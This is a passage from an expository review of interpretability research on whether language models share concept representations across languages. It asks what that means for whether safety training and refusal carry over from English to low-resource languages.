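*Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026) found a similar order in a wider sample. It compared 196 basic concepts in 81 languages, using two models trained on many languages at once. The correlation between languages was higher for a group that included numbers, time, colours and tools (0.13 in one model and 0.08 in the other) than for animals, plants, landscape and movement (0.08 and 0.02). These correlations are so low that the method probably causes much of the disagreement. The researchers gave the models single words without context, and note that their results still need checking against speakers' judgements.

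The evidence on abstract words conflicts. Thompson and colleagues found no relation between how concrete a word is and how well its meaning aligns across languages. Lewis and colleagues found that agreement rose steadily from abstract words to concrete ones. They attribute the different result to their larger random sample of words and their use of all distances between words instead of only the nearest neighbours. If Lewis and colleagues are right, words for ideas such as injustice agree less in meaning across languages than words for food or body parts.

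Words for numbers, time and close family are therefore the most likely to have meanings structured the same way across languages. In the dictionary data, languages agree more on body parts than on emotions. They agree least on everyday actions and movement, many details of the natural world, and the finer distinctions between emotions.

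## Why the same shape does not guarantee transfer

Most of the evidence on premise 1 so far concerns single words. Requests to a chatbot are usually at least a sentence long, and a language model represents them with hidden states, so comparing hidden states across languages is more relevant to safety training. The cleanest comparison uses models that have each learned only one language, because in a model that has learned several, any similarity between the languages' hidden states could come from the network they share.

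### Models that have learned one language

Zhou and colleagues made this comparison with Goldfish, a family of small single-language models. They chose nine languages, including Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi and Japanese, with about a gigabyte of text for each. The models shared a design but no weights, vocabulary or text. In a sample from each of the eight non-English collections, at most 0.1% of the lines were English.

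The final layers of two models had an average CKA of 0.78 when each sentence was paired with its translation, and 0.17 when the pairing was random. English and German scored 0.82, while Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64. The best predictor of the score was how much two languages differ in sentence structure, with a correlation of −0.64. Models that were worse at predicting their own language also had lower scores, and scores rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 megabytes to a gigabyte. The result doesn't depend on the Goldfish design, because five models from different research groups, each larger and with about a billion weights, averaged 0.71 for matched sentences and 0.18 for shuffled ones.

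CKA suggests that a rotation might fit but doesn't provide one, so Zhou and colleagues fitted a rotation for each pair of languages on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested it on about 1,000 others. After the rotation, the nearest sentence in the other language was the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it. A general linear map was correct 81.4% of the time and a small neural network 80.9%, although both had smaller squared errors than the rotation. Orthogonal maps had the same advantage in the earlier work on word vectors.

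The fit is still far from exact. For English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, the error remaining after rotation was 79% to 93% as large as the target vectors, even at a middle layer where retrieval works especially well. About nine-tenths of that error lay outside the ten directions along which the target sentences varied most. The spaces therefore match along their main directions and differ in many minor ones. Finding the right translation among a thousand varied sentences probably requires only the main directions, so success at it is weak evidence that the spaces also match on finer distinctions.

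Zhou and colleagues then checked whether rotated hidden states still work inside another model. They ran the English model on "The capital of France is" and saved its hidden states at the word *France*. They rotated these states and used them to replace the German model's states for a different country in the German version of the sentence. A trial succeeded if this raised the probability the German model gave to Paris. Across five target languages, 66% to 85% of trials succeeded. When the inserted states came from the target model itself, 76% to 98% succeeded, which is the most one could expect from any map. With random vectors, about half succeeded.

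These rates are easy to overrate because a trial counts as a success even if Paris remains an unlikely answer. The researchers also chose the starting layer that gave the best results for each language. With a fixed starting layer, the rate for capitals in German was about 80% instead of 85%. The same rotation worked for other kinds of facts, though less well for some.

| Fact (English to German) | German model's own states | Rotated English states | Random vectors |
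|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 97.6 | 79.7 | 48.5 |
| Country of a city | 96.2 | 74.7 | 43.3 |
| City of a landmark | 76.7 | 60.7 | 38.9 |
| Continent of a country | 87.9 | 53.3 | 5.3 |
| Author of a work | 54.5 | 47.0 | 17.4 |

The scores are percentages of successful trials.

The evidence is thinner for low-resource languages. English and Swahili had a CKA of 0.82 at the middle layer, compared with 0.24 after shuffling, but about 1.5% of the Swahili lines were English. The Swahili model also learned from a gigabyte of text, far more than the 400,000 words of the Quechua Wikipedia. Zhou and colleagues didn't try the rotation or the inserted states on any low-resource language, and fitting a rotation requires translated sentences, which these languages often lack.

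Even so, this is the best evidence yet for premise 1. The models had nothing in common except the world their texts describe and, for the smaller models, their design.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The *Platonic representation hypothesis* predicts this kind of resemblance. It holds that models converge on a common representation of reality as they improve. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola named it in 2024 after Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, photographs, English sentences and Swahili sentences are different shadows of one world, and a good enough model of any of them would recover the same arrangement of things. The original evidence was that more capable language models arranged captions in a way that more closely matched how vision models arranged the corresponding images.

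Gröger and colleagues' calibration removed much of that trend for CKA but not for shared neighbours. They propose a weaker version of the hypothesis, which they call Aristotelian, in which models come to agree on which items are near each other but not on the distances, even the short ones. They regard this as a refinement, because two spaces with the same distances must also have the same neighbours, while the reverse is not true. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that neighbour scores and CKA differ both in scale, one being local and the other global, and in what they compare, so a contrast between them doesn't show which difference is responsible.

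*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that the hypothesis is incomplete until someone specifies which transformations leave two spaces "the same". If any invertible linear map is allowed, agreement on a small sample can be almost automatic, as it was for the 300 English words and 300 arbitrary Spanish ones. Allowing only distance-preserving maps would generally rule out a match between models with different widths and vocabularies. Whether two spaces match also depends on the test inputs, since they could agree on news and differ on medical questions.

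*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the philosophical inference that similar models reflect a single underlying reality. It also describes a more modest reading, in which the models recover the statistical structure that produced their data. This reading is enough to support premise 1.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a version of the hypothesis for an idealised kind of network. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) learns from pairs of inputs that its designers treat as views of the same thing, such as two captions of one photograph. Training moves the two vectors in each pair closer together while keeping the whole set of vectors spread out. Suppose that the world has a finite number of situations, that every photograph or caption determines which situation it shows, and that the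 designers pair the same situations in both media. Training on photographs and training on captions are then the same mathematical problem. If that problem has only one best solution apart from rotations, two perfectly trained networks will both reach it, and their spaces will differ only by a rotation.

The theorem comes close to premise 1 if we replace photographs and captions with English and Swahili. But its conditions are hard to meet, because speakers of the two languages don't write about the same situations equally often, and a sentence rarely determines the whole situation. Balestriero and LeCun also prove that the mismatch between two spaces stays below a limit that grows with the difference between their pairings, so the spaces can still match closely when that difference is small.

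Even under ideal conditions, the theorem doesn't determine the rotation. In their setting, every best solution has an average of zero and a covariance matrix (the table of how its coordinates vary together) equal to the identity I. Applying a rotation Q changes the covariance to

Q I Qᵀ = I

so the averages and covariances of unpaired data fit every rotation equally well. With k dimensions, k suitable known pairs are enough to determine it. Subtler patterns in the data can sometimes reveal the rotation without any pairs, as the programs that built dictionaries from unlabelled words showed.

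For models that predict the next word, the theory guarantees even less. Such a model gives word v in context c the score h(c) · w(v), where h(c) is the context's vector and w(v) is the word's vector. Doubling one coordinate of every context vector and halving the same coordinate of every word vector leaves every score and prediction unchanged but changes the distances between contexts. So prediction alone can't explain why a rotation worked so well for Zhou and colleagues. The way training adjusts the weights probably explains part of it.

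### Shape and coordinates

The experiments with separate models give a reason to be cautious about premise 2. Without a rotation, English hidden states retrieved almost no translations, and in the German model they did worse than random vectors. This is to be expected, since nothing ties the coordinates of two separate networks together.

A multilingual model has one set of coordinates, but it can still store two languages in separate parts of that space. Suppose it stores English in the first half of its coordinates and Swahili in the second half. If m is the list of numbers for a meaning, the English sentence has the vector (m, 0) and the Swahili one has (0, m). All distances within English equal the corresponding distances within Swahili, so CKA is 1 and the neighbours match perfectly. Suppose also that a danger detector trained on English computes r · h, where h is the sentence's vector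 and r = (d, 0). It gives d · m for an English message but 0 for the Swahili translation, however dangerous the message is.

Doshi and colleagues therefore distinguish two properties. *Geometric similarity* means that two sets of representations have the same pattern of distances or neighbours, even if their coordinates differ. *Coordinate alignment* means that two languages encode the same content along the same directions of one space, so a detector fitted to one language also works on the other. Premise 1 is about geometric similarity, and premise 2 is about coordinate alignment.

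### A grammar with shared upper levels

Doshi and colleagues invented pairs of artificial languages to find out when each property appears. Each sentence starts as a single symbol, which expands into two symbols on the level below. Each of these expands into two more, and after four rounds the sentence has 16 words. Every level has 16 possible symbols, and each symbol can expand in four ways.

The two languages use the same symbols and rules on the upper levels but different ones on the lower levels. We can think of the upper levels as what a sentence is about and the lower levels as its wording. A sentence and its translation have the same upper part, which each language expands by its own rules. Languages that share more levels are more closely related.

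The best way to predict the next word in the artificial sentences is to infer the hidden symbols above the words seen so far, then work back down to the next word. Doshi and colleagues calculated each step of this procedure and compared it with transformers trained on those sentences. In both, translations were most similar in the middle layers, where the shared upper symbols are represented. Similarity increased with the number of shared levels and the amount of training text, and was lower when one language made up only a small part of the text.

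Separate networks, each trained on one of the two languages, showed much the same pattern. This fits what Zhou and colleagues found with real languages, including the weaker match for distant ones. The model explains how similar shapes could arise without any contact between the languages. It isn't independent evidence that English and Swahili share their upper levels, because the artificial languages share theirs by design.

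Doshi and colleagues tested coordinate alignment by *cross-probing*. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off a hidden state h. Here it computes a score for each possible upper symbol z,

score(z) = W(z) · h + b(z)

and picks the symbol with the highest score. They fitted the weights W and b on sentences in language A and then applied them, without any change, to sentences in language B. If the two languages encode the symbol along the same directions, the probe works on both. If one encoding is a rotated version of the other, the probe can fail even though language B's hidden states contain all the information.

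The outcome depended on *code-switching*, the mixing of languages within a text. In each training sentence, every part below the shared levels switched to the other language with probability ε. When ε was zero, the probe never worked well on the second language, no matter how much text the network had learned from. The two languages shared all the network's weights and had similar shapes inside it, but their coordinates didn't align.

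When ε was above zero, alignment appeared once there was enough text, and the amount required was proportional to 1/ε. The reason is simple. A network learns that two patterns belong together by meeting them together often enough. Patterns from different languages meet only in mixed sentences, and among P training sentences the number of such meetings is proportional to εP. If alignment takes a fixed number C of meetings, then

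εP = C, so P = C/ε

If the share of mixed sentences is ten times smaller, a network needs ten times as much text. This rule puts a language with little text at a double disadvantage, because even a large share of mixed sentences amounts to only a few.

The similarity measures barely detected any of this. Doshi and colleagues' theoretical networks stored the two languages in separate blocks of coordinates, like (m, 0) and (0, m) above, but their similarity scores were still close to those of the trained networks.

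### Two languages of arithmetic

Alignment can also arise without mixed text. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026) reports it in a network that never saw two languages in the same example. The network learned arithmetic in two languages with separate symbols for the numbers 0 to 112. The numbers wrap around after 112, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 = 7. It trained on 30% of the possible problems and had to solve at least 98% of the rest in each language.

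Someone learning a foreign language's number words only from sums might take every word to mean half its actual value. All the sums would still come out right, since 6 + 8 = 14 would become 3 + 4 = 7, so the learner couldn't detect the mistake from them.

Riemenschneider and Frank counted all such possibilities. Let σ relabel the numbers in a problem and τ relabel the answers. (The two can differ because the network has separate weights for reading and producing numbers.) The sums remain correct if

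τ(a + b) = σ(a) + σ(b)

for all a and b. Setting b = 0 gives τ(a) = σ(a) + σ(0). Substituting this back shows that the function g(x) = σ(x) − σ(0) satisfies g(a + b) = g(a) + g(b), so g only multiplies its input by a constant k. The solutions are therefore

σ(x) = kx + δ and τ(x) = kx + 2δ

with 112 possible values for k, which can't be zero, and 113 for δ. That makes 112 × 113 = 12,656 relabellings, counting the one that changes nothing. No answer keeps its place in all of them.

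Other operations narrow the choice of relabelling. In subtraction, δ cancels out and the answers become k(a − b), so an answer of zero stays zero. Taking the larger of two numbers, max(a, b), narrows it much further. Since max(a, a) = a, the relabelling must be the same for problems and answers, and it must also keep the numbers in order, which only the relabelling that changes nothing does.

The researchers trained networks on different combinations of operations. For each answer, they averaged the hidden states in each language, subtracted that language's overall average, and computed the cosine between the two results. They also measured cross-lingual transfer by training a classifier in one language to recognise problems whose answer is 0, then testing it in the other language, where guessing would be right half the time. They ran a separate test for problems whose answer is 1.

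| Training | Relabellings left | Cosine for zero | Cosine for other answers | Transfer for "answer is 0" | Transfer for "answer is 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 12,656 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 49% | 49% |
| Addition, learned as two tasks | 12,656 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 49% | 55% |
| Subtraction | 12,656 | 0.91 | −0.02 | 85% | 49% |
| Addition and subtraction | 112 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 81% | 52% |
| Addition and maximum | 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 78% | 77% |

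The average cosine over all answers was 0.015 with addition alone, so the numbers didn't align, but it was 0.843 with both addition and the maximum. Subtraction aligned only zero, the one number it identifies. Transfer followed the same pattern. A second copy of addition, which gave the network more training but no new information about which number is which, made almost no difference.

The networks trained only on addition encoded answers in both languages within nearly the same eight directions, with an overlap of 0.944 compared with 0.211 for random directions. Removing the directions found in one language lowered accuracy in the other by 99 percentage points. Both languages therefore depended on the same small part of the network, but a given direction within it stood for different numbers in each. Finding that two languages use the same part of a model is not enough to establish premise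 2.

Even the best networks fell well short of full alignment. Riemenschneider and Frank fed in problems in one language and read the answers with the other language's output symbols. The networks trained on addition and maximum were right only 12.5% of the time, far above the 0.9% expected by chance but much lower than a cosine of 0.843 might suggest.

These results narrow the conclusion of Doshi and colleagues, because alignment appeared without any mixed text. But the artificial grammars in Doshi and colleagues' work also suggest a limit to these results. The shared upper rules were random, so they probably left few ways to relabel the symbols, yet the network didn't align them without mixed sentences. Relations that identify each concept seem to make alignment possible without ensuring that training finds it. Riemenschneider and Frank expect rarely mentioned things and low-resource languages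 to align less reliably.

Natural languages have far more relations than arithmetic does, which should help a model match words across languages. *Fever* is related to children, thermometers, malaria and clinics, and few other words have the same relations. But the relations have to be the same in both languages. If Swahili *homa* lacks the relation to danger that *fever* has, the difference could make a model less likely to match the two words.

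### Two copies of English

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested the same point on ordinary text, which is much more complex than artificial grammars or clock arithmetic. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, they trained models on two copies of English. Before a model processes text, a program splits it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. In the second copy, the researchers added a constant to every number, so the two "languages" had the same grammar, meanings and writing habits but no tokens in common.

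They then mixed 2,048 invented facts into the training text, such as the existence of a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared up to about 1,000 times in each copy. Afterwards, the researchers tested the model with multiple-choice questions in copy A and fitted the formula

accuracy in A = α + β(A) · N(A) + β(B) · N(B)

where N(A) and N(B) are the numbers of times the fact appeared in each copy. The transfer score is 100 × β(B)/β(A). It is 100% if reading a fact in copy B helps as much as reading it in copy A, and 0% if it doesn't help at all. The published scores average both directions.

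The score was −2.6%, indistinguishable from zero given the measurement noise. A model with 7 billion weights, about 20 times as many, scored −1.5%. When both copies used the same documents apart from the invented facts, the score was −0.1%. Yet the embeddings of the two copies had similar structures, and a linear map could largely align them, though matching tokens didn't correspond without it.

Premise 1 therefore does not entail premise 2. No two human languages could be more alike than English and a copy of English with renumbered tokens, yet when a model learned both, what it knew in one was of no use in the other.

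Alignment did appear when the researchers forced it. When the two copies shared half of each token's embedding, the score rose to 82.7%, but when they shared a fifth, it was only 8.6%. When matching tokens only started with identical embeddings, the score was 78.6%, so training had undone some of the initial alignment.

Real languages also scored low in these experiments. English and Arabic reached 0.9% in the small model and 5.9% in the large one, and English and Russian reached 1.9% in the small one. Replacing each Arabic word with its English dictionary translation, but keeping the Arabic word order and grammar, raised the small model's score to 12.6%. With a shuffled dictionary, the score was only 3.0%, so most of the gain depended on the shared tokens having the same meanings. The remaining gap suggests that differing tokens are only part of the problem. These scores are for isolated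 facts, and a general habit such as declining dangerous requests might transfer more easily.

### How much mixed text helps

The rule of Doshi and colleagues suggests that mixed text should improve transfer in real models, but the evidence from real text conflicts. When Gaber and colleagues replaced random words in their English and Arabic documents with dictionary translations, the transfer score rose only to 2.2%. Swapping single words may be a poor imitation of how people mix languages.

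Two other studies removed naturally occurring mixed-language web text from the training data. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) found that a model trained without it had a perplexity of 66.0 instead of 40.5 (higher means worse predictions) and scored about 5 points lower on benchmarks. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that removing all bilingual documents, only 2% of the collection, cut translation scores by 56%, but barely changed performance on cross-lingual question answering and general reasoning.

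The studies probably disagree partly because they measured different things. Translation requires knowing which words correspond, and documents with parallel text provide that information. Other tasks may draw on other links between languages. Even without bilingual documents, a web collection can contain names, numerals and borrowed words that are written the same way in several languages, and those languages describe many of the same relations between things. The artificial grammars had no words in common, so results from them probably overstate how much depends on mixed sentences.

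A high similarity score between English and Swahili therefore does not show whether premise 2 is true. To test it, researchers must either fit a detector on English hidden states and apply it unchanged to Swahili ones, or change the model along a direction found in English and see what happens to its Swahili answers.

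## Shared concepts inside multilingual models

If a multilingual model uses the same coordinates for all its languages, hidden states from one language should work unchanged in another. Researchers test this mainly by *activation patching*, inserting hidden states from one prompt while the model processes another. Zhou and colleagues did this between separate English and German models, where the hidden states had to be rotated. Within one model, researchers patch without a rotation, and if the output changes as expected, that is evidence for premise 2.

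### Moving a concept between languages

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a translation from Estonian to French. The model sees a few Estonian words with their French translations, then has to translate *seelik*, Estonian for "skirt". In separate runs, the model has translated the word for "mill" from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian. The researchers average its hidden states for "mill" over those runs and replace its hidden states for *seelik* with that average. The model then answers *moulin*, French for "mill", although neither French nor Estonian contributed to the average.

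Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, developed this test to decide between two possibilities. In the first, a model represents concept and language independently, so the hidden state for a word is roughly a sum

h = c + l

where c depends only on the concept and l only on the language. Averaging over k languages gives c + (l₁ + … + lₖ)/k, which keeps the concept intact and blurs the language. In the second, the two are entangled, and the average should be a muddle that translates badly.

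The researchers first looked for the layers at which the model determines the output language and the concept, using the 32-layer, 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. One prompt asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and another for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the hidden state at the end of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. Copying at any of the first 12 layers left the answer as "lemon" in Chinese. At the next few layers the answer became *limone*, "lemon" in Italian, and after that it became *libro*, "book" in Italian. The model therefore determines the output language before the concept, and the language can change while the concept stays the same.

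They then averaged the hidden states for a concept over prompts with five different input languages and inserted the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt. This made the correct Chinese word more probable than inserting hidden states from a single prompt did. Averaging over several prompts in the same two languages did not produce this gain, so the improvement came from mixing languages. The result also held in other models, including the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 and Aya 23, which its developers trained specifically to be multilingual.

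This makes entanglement unlikely, but a model that stores English meanings as (m, 0) and Swahili ones as (0, m) could still pass the test. The average is (m/2, m/2), and later layers that have learned to translate from either half could recover the meaning. A danger detector fitted to this model's English would still fail on its Swahili. Dumas and colleagues also tested only simple concepts, not those specific to one language, such as German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature.

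### How sharing develops during training

Körner and colleagues repeated the test on 26 saved stages, or checkpoints, of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mostly on European languages. They used 256 pairs of nouns with human translations, and the model had to answer in English, Russian or Chinese. For French to English, for example, they averaged over 42 language pairs that included neither French nor English.

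For most language pairs, at nearly every stage of training, the model translated a word at least as accurately with the inserted average as without it. The researchers also tried inserting hidden states from prompts in which the model copied an English word. Early in training, these worked better than the average across other languages when the answer had to be in English. For Russian and Chinese answers, the average worked as well or better. If the model had first built an English concept space and only later extended it to other languages, the English hidden states should have had a clear early lead for every answer language. Körner and colleagues conclude that shared concepts emerge early in training.

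How well a language connects to the shared concepts depends on how much of the training data is in that language. English made up half of the data for most of training, Chinese 3–4% and Russian 2–3%. Inserting the average helped English answers most and Russian answers least. But this compares only three output languages, and Russian has many word forms, which gave the model more chances to choose the right word in the wrong form. The model largely failed at ordinary translation into or out of Swahili and Welsh, which were missing from the training data. Cantonese was also missing, but the model translated it fairly well, probably because it resembles Mandarin.

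In the last tenth of training, translation improved most for languages with smaller shares of the training data, such as Polish, Finnish and Estonian. Körner and colleagues suggest that this was because the developers had added texts translated into many languages at once, whereas the earlier translations were mainly to or from English. The developers had also raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34.4%, so the added translations may not explain all of the improvement.

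The researchers also reinterpreted some of the gains after reading the answers one by one. French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model normally translated it as "avocado", but with the average inserted it answered "attorney", which counted as correct. Most of the other languages use separate words for lawyers and avocados, so averaging had removed the second meaning without making the model better at French. The model also tended to copy French *tour* unchanged, as if it were the English word, and answered "tower" only with the average inserted.

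Such a change can also lose meaning. If Swahili *homa* covers both a passing fever and a dangerous one, a concept averaged over other languages might keep the medical meaning and drop the milder one the writer intended.

### The opposite of small

Another approach is to trace which parts of a model contribute to an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models. The researchers used a tool that breaks the network's activity into *features*, patterns that each tend to occur with one recognisable thing, such as smallness or a quotation in French. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages. Together, these features activated features for largeness, while others tracked the language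 and selected a suitable word.

The full analysis, published in the company's online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, found 27 features in the shared parts of the process. Twenty of them were active for all three prompts, though only ten were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams of all three. The researchers then changed one part at a time:

- They replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question.
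- They replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", again from English, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- They replaced the features that track the language, and the answer appeared in a different language with its meaning unchanged.

The first two changes come close to the test that premise 2 requires, because features found in English worked in French and Chinese without conversion. But the synonym features changed the answer only when amplified to about four times their natural strength. The experiment shows that the shared route exists, but not how much the model relies on it in ordinary use.

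To see whether such sharing is common, the researchers compared paragraphs on many subjects with their translations. If A is the set of features active anywhere in a paragraph and B the set active in its translation, the overlap is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. Unrelated paragraphs provided the baseline. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and low at the beginning and end of the network. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of features that a smaller model did, and the improvement was especially large between Chinese and the two European languages. Anthropic attributes this to size, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Claude also produced the translations, which may follow the English more closely than text by native writers would.

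In a follow-up they describe as preliminary, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025, *Circuits Updates*) found that the overlap also depends on context. English and French shared more features in the last sentence of a paragraph than in the first. Unrelated sentences showed the opposite pattern, so the increase probably comes from a fuller representation of the meaning. A short question may therefore benefit less from shared concepts than a message with several sentences of background.

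Multilingual models also share representations of tasks across languages. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) extracted a vector that represents the task of translating from English into one other language, such as French. When they added it to the hidden states of three small models, correct translations rose in the models' rankings of possible words in ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Removing the vector's direction made translation worse in several languages but changed scores on general tests by only a point or two. A rise from 10,000th to 5,000th place would count as a large improvement, so the models did not necessarily produce the right word. The result is still relevant to safety training in a way that the experiments on single nouns are not, because declining a request, like translating, is something a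 model does with a text.

### Training without English

English dominates the training data of most models, so the shared space could depend on it. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the data, depending on the model, and the rest was split evenly among the other four languages. They also trained one model on equal amounts of those four languages and no English.

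They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages. If p(l) is the share of a feature's active passages that are in language l, its score is the entropy

H = −Σ p(l) log p(l)

rescaled to run from 0, for a feature active in only one language, to 1, for a feature equally active in all of them. In every 12-layer model the average score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The model without English showed the same pattern, with its peak at layers 5 and 6. Models with only four layers did not, so a network may need a certain depth for a shared middle to form.

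Shared middle layers therefore don't depend on English. The score alone cannot show that these layers contain shared meanings, because a feature could be equally active in five languages for a different reason in each. Harrasse and colleagues also traced individual answers, including the next item in a list of weekdays or seasons, and again found groups of multilingual features in the middle layers.

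Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, found much less sharing with a different tool. They grouped the hidden states of English and Mandarin words into clusters, which they treated as concepts, and worked out how each sentence was distributed over the clusters. For a sentence and its translation, the shared amount is

Σ min( p(c), q(c) )

where p(c) and q(c) are the shares of the two sentences that fall in cluster c. As a control, they shuffled the translations.

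| Model | Correct translations | Shuffled translations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 |

The figures are averages over all layers. Most of the raw overlap has nothing to do with meaning, since shuffled translations produce it too. The difference between real and shuffled translations is larger for the Qwen models than for Llama. It shrinks slightly as the Qwen models grow, which doesn't support the idea that size by itself increases sharing. GPT-2, trained almost entirely on English, shows no sharing beyond chance.

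These low numbers may be compatible with Anthropic's, because many of the clusters capture grammar rather than meaning, and the averages include the early and late layers, where other researchers also found little sharing. But Specht and colleagues found the greatest excess at layer 10 of 64 in the largest Qwen model, well before the middle, so which layers count as shared evidently depends partly on the tool.

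### English-like or neutral?

Researchers disagree about whether the middle layers contain English representations that the model later converts into other languages, or whether they contain concepts that aren't specific to any language.

The debate grew out of an experiment by Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?* A model normally scores every possible next token using only its final hidden state. The *logit lens* does the same with a hidden state from an earlier layer, which shows the answer the model would give if it had to stop there. Wendler and colleagues used it on Llama 2, whose training data was about 90% English, while the model translated words such as French *fleur* into Chinese. In the middle layers the most probable answer was "flower", and the Chinese word became more probable only near the end. In the largest version, which has 80 layers,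 neither language stood out in the first 40, English dominated the next 30, and Chinese dominated the last 10.

Wendler and colleagues propose that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words of other languages. They reject the simpler explanation that it translates into English and back. In the middle layers, most of each hidden state lies in directions that hardly affect the choice of the next token, so the logit lens can't detect what those directions contain. Tokenization may also help explain why English becomes probable before the target language. When the task was just to repeat a Chinese word, Chinese became probable as early as English did. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones.

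Part of the disagreement comes from how later papers summarise earlier ones. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites both Wendler's and Anthropic's studies as evidence that models think in English, but Anthropic's researchers found multilingual features in the middle layers and describe English as the default *output*. In their study, the shared features for "large" act quite directly on the English word, while other languages depend more on additional features of their own.

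Several results suggest that the middle layers of multilingual models do not work purely in English. Harrasse and colleagues found that languages shared representations in the middle layers even without any English training. Körner's mixture of other languages worked at least as well as English hidden states for Russian and Chinese answers. Dumas and colleagues also left English prompts out of their averages, but their experiment is weaker evidence because a bias towards English common to all the prompts would remain in the average.

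Similarity to English can't by itself show that a model's shared concepts are centred on English, because languages that met at a neutral centre would also be close to English. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that, in R1-Qwen-32B, hidden states are closer to those of English for high-resource languages than for other languages, and suggests that the high-resource languages converge on an English-centred way of reasoning. A better comparison also measures how similar the other languages are to each other. In the models of Harrasse and colleagues, the features associated with other languages overlapped with those of English by 77% to 84%, depending on how much English the model was trained on, and with each other by 89%.

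A related weakness of Wendler's measurements is that they covered only English and the language of the answer. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) revisits the question with more candidate languages, using copying, translation and missing-word prompts.

Most likely, the middle layers are shared but lean towards English when English dominates the training data. Premise 2 could hold with or without this lean, since it requires only that the languages use the same directions. The lean matters more for what those directions represent. If the shared concept of fever comes mostly from English text, a Swahili message that activates it will also activate English associations.

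### Alignment and correct answers

If shared coordinates are useful, a model should do better on questions whose hidden states lie close to those of their English versions. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction on individual questions in *Can you map it to English?*. They gave an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 multiple-choice tests of reading comprehension, story endings and everyday cause and effect. On reading comprehension, it scored 80.3% in English, 69.3% in Italian and 55.4% in both Hindi and Thai.

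For each language, the researchers compared the questions the model answered correctly in both that language and English with those it answered correctly only in English. One of their measures pairs a question with each possible answer. It counts the question as aligned if every pair is closer to its own translation than to the translation of a pair with a different answer. Alignment was higher for the questions answered correctly in both languages in 30 of 33 comparisons.

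The 33 comparisons are weaker evidence than 33 independent results would be, because they apply three measures to the same 11 combinations of test and language. Only eight of the differences were statistically significant. Easier questions might also lead to both better alignment and more correct answers, without one causing the other.

Activation patching provides better evidence. For 148 reading questions that the model answered correctly in English but not in Italian, the researchers inserted the English hidden state into the Italian run just before the answer. At layer 14, this corrected 68.9% of the answers. Some of these corrections could come from information about the answer letter alone, so the researchers also inserted hidden states from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. For 41.2% of the questions, only the hidden state from the matching English question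 corrected the answer.

The English hidden state therefore contained information about the question that the Italian one lacked, and the rest of the network could use it without conversion. This supports premise 2 for Italian, although the model didn't reach that usable representation from the Italian text. Alignment was also lower for Hindi and Thai than for languages closer to English, such as Spanish and German.

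### What stays specific to a language

The first and last layers differ most between languages. The first layers have to assemble words from tokens. Harrasse and colleagues found that their models did worse in Arabic partly because the tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, even though it had learned from equal amounts of all five languages. The first few layers then reassembled the fragments into words instead of working out what the words meant.

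Near the model's output, a small set of features determines the language of the answer. Switching off the features for one language and adding those for another made words in the new language much more probable, though a perfect answer usually required further changes. Extra training in Arabic, Chinese or German changed a model's late layers most. Much of the weakness in these languages therefore seems to come from difficulty turning shared concepts into the right words. Words such as "the" and "a" also relied mostly on language-specific features throughout the network.

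Knowledge of particular facts may also be language-specific. Gaber and colleagues found that reading an invented fact in English hardly helped a model answer questions about it in Arabic. This finding is compatible with shared features for size or opposites, because those concepts come up constantly in every language and a particular fact comes up only rarely. A model could have a single concept of fever for English and Swahili and still fail to apply what it learned in English about treating fever when answering in Swahili.

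## How models represent refusal in different languages

According to premise 3, safety training acts through the part of a model that its languages share. If so, harmful requests should shift a model's hidden states in the same direction in English and Swahili, and the shift should lead to a refusal in both. Researchers have looked for this shift in open models, whose hidden states anyone can inspect. Most of these models have between 7 and 14 billion weights, far fewer than the largest commercial ones.

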